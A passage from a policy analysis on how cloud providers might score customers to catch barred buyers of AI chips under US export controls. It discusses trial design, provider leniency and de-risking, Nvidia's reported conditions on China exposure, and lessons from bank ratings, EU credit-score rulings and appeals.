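In an early experiment, *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates*, Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta (2014) built a small cloud from three mini-PCs. They ran ordinary data processing, heavy calculations, cryptocurrency mining, a simulated network failure and an attack by 50 virtual machines on another. Every five seconds they recorded processor, disk and network use, the kind of data providers collect for billing. The attack stood out clearly, but mining partly overlapped with ordinary heavy calculation. They also couldn't distinguish Bitcoin mining from Litecoin mining and had to combine them. The experiment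 suggests that billing data can reveal some kinds of misuse. But it had no real customers, ownership records or realistic base rate, so it also can't show how precise a customer score would be.

A useful trial would need several providers. If one provider with 20 targets measured a recall of 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points, too wide to distinguish the score reliably from the volume tier. Five such providers would together have 50,000 customers and 100 targets, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

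Barred buyers would be the best first target, since a full check can often confirm that a customer is barred. The regulator would write down each design's signals, weights and cutoffs before seeing any results. Each provider would then record the signals for all its customers on the same day, mostly from data it already collects. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Those reports could help the regulator combine accounts that one company has split between providers.

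Investigators would fully check all 6,000 high- and medium-volume customers at the five providers and a random tenth of the 44,000 low-volume ones, for a total of 10,400 checks. Investigators should not know which designs had flagged a customer, since they might look harder at flagged customers. If each check takes one working day, this is about a year's work for 47 people. Even then, the low-volume sample would contain on average only one of the ten or so low-volume targets, so the results for low-volume customers would remain very uncertain.

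The regulator could then calculate precision and recall for every design. It could also compare the designs using the same number of checks for each, since a design can raise its recall just by flagging more customers. Removing one signal at a time would show how much each adds, including whether workload monitoring finds enough extra targets to justify its intrusion.

A full check will still miss some well-hidden owners, so the trial would overestimate recall. To test how well the designs work against concealment, a security firm could open accounts through shell companies and disguise some of the workloads. The regulator should also repeat the main trial a year or two after providers start using a score. By then targets will have had time to learn which signals matter, and the likelihood ratios from the first trial may no longer hold.

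## Discretion, inconsistency and opacity in provider scoring

A trial like this would test each design as the regulator wrote it. In everyday use, a provider's staff would decide what counts as an ownership tie, when to override a score and whether to keep the customer. Their employer earns its money from large customers and risks penalties for serving the wrong ones.

### Why providers may be too lenient or too strict

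Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of data centers in Southeast Asia. One of them, Tencent, has a deal to lease 100,000 chips there from Oracle. At $1.80 an hour, the H100 price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 100,000 chips would bring in about $1.6 billion a year. Tencent is known to be Chinese, but if a customer of that size had an unclear owner, a provider would find it hard to keep to EBA's condition that profit must not affect a rating.

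Banking has a well-documented case of a lenient rating. When HSBC settled with the US Justice Department in 2012, it admitted that from 2006 to 2009 its American bank had put Mexico in its lowest category for money-laundering risk, despite evidence of serious problems there. Because of that one rating, the bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in penalties.

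Fear of such penalties can also make a provider too strict. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that serving a particular customer will turn out to be a serious violation, which would cost it $500 million in fines and lost chip supply. The expected loss is $500,000. A full check costs $20,000 and catches 80% of violations, so with the check the expected cost is

(0.20 × $500,000) + $20,000 = $120,000

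and the provider should refuse any customer that earns it less than that. The Chinese carmaker's design studio in Munich, with its 64 chips, would pay about $1 million a year at $1.80 an hour. If the provider keeps 10% of that as profit, it earns $101,000 and does better to refuse. A customer with 800 chips would earn it about $1.26 million and could stay. The provider therefore turns away the small rental, which needs no license under the remote access rule, and keeps the large one, which might need one.

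These figures are invented, and halving the penalty would save the studio's contract. But whatever the numbers, a fixed cost per customer will burden small customers most.

### De-risking by banks

In banking, de-risking means closing or refusing accounts for a whole category of customers instead of managing each customer's risk. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied the practice in two 2018 reports.

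GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% of them, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points, limited accounts for customers they considered high-risk, or didn't offer them at all, because these customers drew closer attention from regulators. The same estimated share had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. Some of these closures had a specific cause, such as suspicious transactions or a customer who didn't answer questions, so the 80% doesn't measure unfair refusals. But when banks limited accounts, they were responding to the regulator's attention as well as to the customer's behavior.

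For the second report, GAO interviewed 12 companies that send migrants' money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, and 9 had moved some money outside the banking system, for example with cash couriers. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but de-risking can defeat its own purpose when it pushes companies to use cash, which investigators find much harder to trace than bank transfers. Similarly, a cloud customer that loses its account with a careful provider may end up with a reseller that keeps poor records.

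### Nvidia's conditions for cloud companies

The chip market had its own version of de-risking in 2026, driven by suppliers. After BIS issued its May guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia that left out more than half of its previous customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* adds that Nvidia staff visit customers' data centers and verify their contracts. Excluded companies can reapply after making changes, but The Next Web says Nvidia hasn't published its criteria. A company that Nvidia dropped because of a minor shareholder may therefore have to guess what to change.

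In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also limited its customers' Chinese business by requiring cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper had five sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story to AFP, and The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify it.

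TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* says that sales representatives and regional managers passed on the condition verbally during the summer, and that it applies worldwide but only to future contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that there seems to be no official document. That may be why the accounts differ on what the 51% measures. TechRadar first calls it a share of revenue from customers outside China and later a share of services to non-Chinese companies. UA.News' *Nvidia will not sell chips to clients renting out more than 50%* relays a CNBC report, based on two sources, that the limit applies to the share of a cloud company's chips.

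The difference matters because Chinese customers may pay more. Suppose a small cloud company rents 480 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm at a 30% higher price than it charges everyone else. The Chinese share is 48% of its chips but

(480 × 1.3) / (480 × 1.3 + 520) = 54.5%

of its revenue. The company meets one version of the condition and fails the other.

After BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November, some suppliers went further. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report of 26 November that sellers of Nvidia chips had warned neoclouds, the newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they would get no more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes this to two people who spoke anonymously, and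 says neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately responded to CNBC.

The table applies these tests to two invented cloud companies.

| Test | 64 of 10,000 H100s rented to the Munich studio | 480 of 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese firm at a 30% higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule's limit of 12 million TPP | Below (1.0 million) | Below (7.6 million) |
| Nvidia's condition, counted in chips | Met | Met |
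| Nvidia's condition, counted in revenue | Met | Not met |
| Sellers' reported warning | No new chips | No new chips |

If the CNBC report is accurate, the sellers' condition is far stricter than the 12 million TPP limit. The first company would have to give up a customer that uses 0.64% of its chips. But the evidence is thin, because both outlets relied on anonymous sources and CNBC's report doesn't show how many sellers issued the warning or whether any has refused an order for this reason.

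Sellers have understandable reasons to be this cautious. BIS claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, so a seller can't be sure that following the current text will protect it from a later reinterpretation. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney also advises scrutinizing customers with "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed countries, although a small shareholding doesn't by itself trigger the license requirement. A ban on all Chinese customers is also easier to apply, because the seller doesn't have to add up anyone's TPP or decide whether two tenants should be counted together.

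Provider scoring might catch some barred buyers that the rule misses, such as a Chinese company that rents 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites. But BIS chose to exempt small rentals and recommender systems, and it invited public comments on that choice. Private suppliers can cancel both exemptions with a phone call, without giving the public a chance to comment.

Another reported case looks like over-compliance but is harder to interpret. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, says Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Chips going to these countries now generally need a license regardless of use, so part of the halt may be ordinary compliance, but some of the disruption seems to come from uncertainty. A cloud executive complained of "no guidance on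 execution", and some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

### Different ratings for the same borrower

Providers may rate the same customer differently even when they all want to be fair. Bank regulators have measured this kind of disagreement among banks. Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans, and regulators let many large banks estimate that risk with their own models. A bank that rates a borrower as safer can hold less capital against the same loan.

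In July 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a comparison of these models. It asked 32 large international banks to rate the same set of governments, banks and companies. The banks estimated each borrower's probability of default and the share of the loan they would lose if it defaulted. The committee calculated that, in the most extreme cases, differences in these estimates could move a bank's reported capital ratio about 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, although most banks were closer to it.

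The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed mainly about how risky the borrowers were. The same pattern among cloud providers would help a regulator. If two providers rank customers in the same order but one gives everyone ten more points, the regulator can align their bands by moving a cutoff. If they rank customers differently, it has to examine how each provider interprets the factors.

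The committee chose types of borrowers that rarely default, so the banks, like cloud providers, had few past cases to learn from. But the banks had decades of experience and close supervision, so scores would probably differ more among cloud providers, at least at first.

Self-interest explains some of the differences in banks' risk estimates. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared the estimates that US banks in the same lending syndicate gave for the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, which made their capital ratios look better. Differences in actual risk can't explain this pattern, because the banks were assessing the same borrower.

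The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by limiting what banks could estimate for themselves. It set minimum values for some estimates and stopped banks from using their own loss estimates for large companies and other banks. It also introduced an overall floor, so if the committee's standard method gives a bank $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, the bank's own models can't reduce that figure below $72.5 billion. Countries have introduced these reforms at different speeds.

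A cloud regulator could set a similar floor by publishing a simple score and letting providers use more elaborate ones, as long as they place no customer more than one band below its simple score. This would limit leniency but not excessive strictness.

### A customer that changes providers

Two cloud providers can rate the same customer differently even if they use the same weights. The Singapore company that rents 800 H100s in Japan is 49% owned by a Shanghai shareholder. Suppose that shareholder also appoints most of the board. Providers A and B both use the ownership-heavy weights from Kestrel's example, in which 60 points or more means high risk.

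Provider A asks for the customer's shareholder agreement, learns about the board and gives ownership the top score. It bases location on the Singapore headquarters, and its own measurements suggest that the customer does a lot of training. Provider B looks only at share percentages, uses the address of the customer's Tokyo accounts office and accepts the customer's statement that it mostly runs finished models.

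| Factor | Weight | A's reading | A's points | B's reading | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute volume | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Location | 6 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Ownership | 9 | 4 | 36 | 3 | 27 |
| Chip type | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Workload | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | | 72 (high) | | 49 (medium) |

Provider A asks for board members' home addresses and an explanation of the workload. The customer moves to Provider B, and A loses about $12.6 million a year in revenue, at $1.80 per chip-hour. A's managers may decide to ask fewer questions next time. The move doesn't change the customer's legal position, and B may still need a license, but B is less likely to find that out.

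When many customers move to a more lenient provider, the results at the strict providers become misleading. Suppose five providers each have 10,000 customers and 20 targets, as in the earlier example, and half of the targets at four of them move to the most lenient provider, which then has 60. At each strict provider, the score now flags about 6 targets instead of 12, but still flags about 24 harmless customers, so its precision falls from 33% to 20%. The score has driven targets away, but staff at the strict providers might think it has stopped working.

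Switching providers takes time and effort, especially for a customer that has to find hundreds of chips when supply is short and copy its data. There are also few large providers to choose from. Allison and Triolo wrote in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the global market for rented computing. If those three used similar scores, customers would find it harder to get a more lenient rating by switching, but a wrongly flagged customer would also have fewer alternatives.

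### Reasons for customers, hints for evaders

A company in the high band has an interest in knowing why, since it may want to correct a mistake, replace an investor or decide whether to stay with the provider. But the same information helps a barred buyer avoid a high score.

Kestrel Imaging got 61 points under the ownership-heavy weights. If the provider published its scale, Kestrel would see that lowering its ownership rating by one step would take off 9 points and put it in the medium band. To do that, its Shenzhen fund could sell shares until it held just under 25%, or transfer them to a nominee and keep control. Selling shares might reduce the risk a little, but using a nominee would make the score worse than having no score, because the provider would relax its scrutiny while the fund kept the same influence.

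The harm from publishing a signal therefore depends on how hard the signal is to fake. Compute volume is the safest to publish and a login address the least safe. Ownership is somewhere in between, because an owner can keep control by paying a nominee instead of really selling, though with some risk of discovery.

Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. A determined buyer could apply through several shell companies with different shareholdings and see which ones the provider questions. Each application would halve the possible range for the cutoff, so six could locate a cutoff between 0% and 50% to within one percentage point. A legitimate start-up is unlikely to try this, so a secret score may confuse honest customers more than dishonest ones.

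### The EU rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has considered similar questions about credit scores under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her roughly how its scores worked but would not disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid responsibility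 for a decision that the lender often couldn't explain.

The second case came from Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. In February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

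For Kestrel, an explanation of this kind might be "with less than 25% of your shares in Shenzhen, you would be in the medium band". That is clear and useful, but it is also what an evader wants to know. The court's solution for trade secrets could help, because an independent authority could see the full score and give the customer only part of it.

But Kestrel couldn't demand any of this under the GDPR, because the regulation protects people and generally not companies. A researcher who rents chips in her own name could rely on both rulings. Kestrel's founders could ask what personal data the provider holds about them, but it is doubtful that a rating of the company counts as a decision about them. Most customers large enough to reach a high tier are companies, so a provider would have little reason to score most of the people who have the clearest rights.

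### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority's risk system shows what can happen when people can't see how a score works. It selected childcare benefit applications for manual review based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

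*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications weren't told why the system had selected each one, so they couldn't recognize and dismiss a weak reason. The authority often demanded the full benefit back over a small mistake, and thousands of families fell into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

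A company in the high band of a cloud score faces much milder consequences than a family that has to repay years of benefits. Using location is also easier to justify in a search for barred buyers, because their legal definition depends on where they are headquartered.

Staff in a hurry can easily confuse where a company is headquartered with the nationality of the people behind it. A Canadian company whose founder was born in Shanghai is not a barred buyer. If a provider adds points for her birthplace, it is using her origin as an easy substitute for checking who owns the company. A provider searching for undisclosed developers has even less reason to add those points.

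Egan and Heim's proposal to collect the nationalities of owners and directors needs a limit. A provider might use nationality to trace who controls a company but leave it out of the score. The provider would lose a weak signal and might miss a few nominee owners or directors, but staff would have to find a relevant connection before treating a founder's nationality as a reason for suspicion.

### Making providers' ratings agree

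A common list of factors would be the easiest remedy for inconsistency, as long as it includes definitions. In the example with 800 chips, suppose a regulator defined location as headquarters and counted control of the board as majority ownership. Provider B would then score location and ownership as A does, and its total would rise from 49 to 64, which is high risk, although B would still believe the customer's statement about its workload. The list would go out of date as chips and evasion methods changed, and each update could take a regulator months. The list would also leave each provider free to choose its weights.

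The regulator could publish the weights too and keep the detection methods confidential. Customers would know that ownership can add up to 36 points, but not which company registers the provider searches, which directors it has linked to closed accounts or which workload patterns raise an alarm. They could predict their rating well enough to plan a contract. But some customers would restructure just enough to get below a cutoff, so the provider would have to look for ownership changes shortly before an order. Published weights might also discourage providers from acting on new evidence that the formula doesn't cover.

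To find out whether providers apply the list in the same way, the regulator could send them all the same test customers, as the Basel Committee did with borrowers. It would write, say, 100 invented files with company records, contracts and usage data. Simply counting how often two providers agree would flatter them. If each puts 80 files in the low band, 15 in the medium band and 5 in the high band at random, they will still agree on

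0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 66.5%

of the files on average. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two providers with these bands that agree on 80 files have a kappa of

(0.80 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665) ≈ 0.40

which is a much less impressive result than 80% sounds.

Test files can also reveal discrimination. The regulator could send two files that differ only in the founder's nationality and see whether the ratings differ. One pair can be enough to show an effect if the scoring is fully automated, but it would take many pairs with human reviewers, because the same person may rate the same file differently on different days.

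Realistic customer files take work to write, and providers that know they are being tested will score more carefully than usual. An invented customer also brings in no revenue, let alone $12.6 million a year, so the files would measure differences in judgment much better than pressure from the sales team.

### Reason codes and appeals

Reason codes are short standard explanations for a decision, such as "25% or more of shares held in a Country Group D:5 country". US law has for decades required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't require them to disclose their formulas. The law covers businesses as well as consumers, although larger businesses may have to request the reasons. Cloud providers could likewise name the two or three factors that added the most points to a customer's score.

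A code would have spared the companies that Nvidia dropped from its list some guesswork. It would also have helped the Dutch officials, if they had received one with each application. The main drawback is that some codes would alert customers that they are being investigated. Banks have the same problem, and US law forbids them to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. A cloud regulator could likewise let providers withhold a reason when they have referred a customer to investigators. But it should then check how often they do this, because providers could use "under investigation" as an excuse to avoid giving reasons.

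Giving customers reasons is of limited use if they can't appeal. A customer should be able to submit a missing document or show that a director shares a name with somebody else, and a person who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal. The amount of work this creates depends on the design. In the example with 10,000 customers, the volume tier flags 192 harmless customers and the score flags about 24. If half of them appeal and each appeal takes a day, appeals take 96 days of work under the volume tier and about 12 under the score.

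Appeals also give the customers that scoring is meant to catch a second chance to present a convincing cover story. A successful appeal can correct a customer's rating without restoring its contract, because a private company can usually refuse business for commercial reasons. The chips may also no longer be available by the time the customer wins. To prevent this, a regulator could require providers to hold the customer's existing capacity until the appeal ends, at least when they have no evidence of an immediate threat, though this would also let a barred buyer keep its chips for a few more weeks.

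### Outside audits and official ratings

An outside auditor sees real accounts, so it can test for leniency in a way that shared test files don't allow. It could compare how often staff lowered the ratings of large and small customers with similar scores. If staff lowered 5% of the high ratings for small accounts and 30% of those for large ones, the provider would need to explain the difference. The difference might be justified, since large companies often have better records and can resolve questions more easily, so the auditor would need to read the written reasons for each override.

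BIS already relies on outside experts for some checks, such as the laboratory tests that the January rule in Federal Register (2026) requires for chip sales to China. Unlike a chip's speed, though, a customer's risk often has no single correct value. Auditors may end up checking only that the paperwork is complete, particularly if the provider chooses and pays them. Megaspeed's clean audit, for example, did not establish who was behind the company. A regulator could assign auditors at random and charge providers a fee, which would make the auditors more independent but also more expensive.

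The most thorough remedy is for the regulator to rate customers itself. All providers would then use the same rating, so customers couldn't shop for a better one and providers' sales teams couldn't lower it. The regulator could also combine accounts that a customer had split between providers.

BIS created something similar for data centers in 2024. Its "Data Center VEU" (validated end user) authorization let it approve trusted data centers that met its conditions, so suppliers didn't need a separate license for each shipment. The Entity List does the opposite by requiring licenses for shipments to listed companies. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, companies now need a license to ship goods covered by US export rules to Megaspeed, and suppliers don't have to assess the company themselves first.

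Rating every cloud customer would take a lot of work, but a regulator could rate only the large ones. If 100 providers each had 50 customers above 12 million TPP, and each rating took one person one working day, the first round would keep about 23 people busy for a year. The staff would also have to update ratings whenever a customer changed owners or started a new kind of work. A start-up waiting for its rating might lose its place in the queue for chips.

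An official mistake would also do more damage than a private one. When one provider misjudges a customer, the customer can try another, but a wrong official rating would affect the customer at every provider. A right of appeal to the courts would help, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review, so Congress would probably have to create a separate right of appeal for official ratings.

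Foreign customers and their governments might object even then. Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that US allies could be wary of letting Washington order a cloud company to cut off customers if they don't clearly understand how Washington makes such decisions. China has already complained about private screening. Asked about Nvidia's reported 51% condition, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" business environment, according to Yeni Şafak. An official rating with published criteria could at least satisfy the demand for transparency. It would also make the US government openly responsible for refusals that it can currently leave to Nvidia and the cloud companies.
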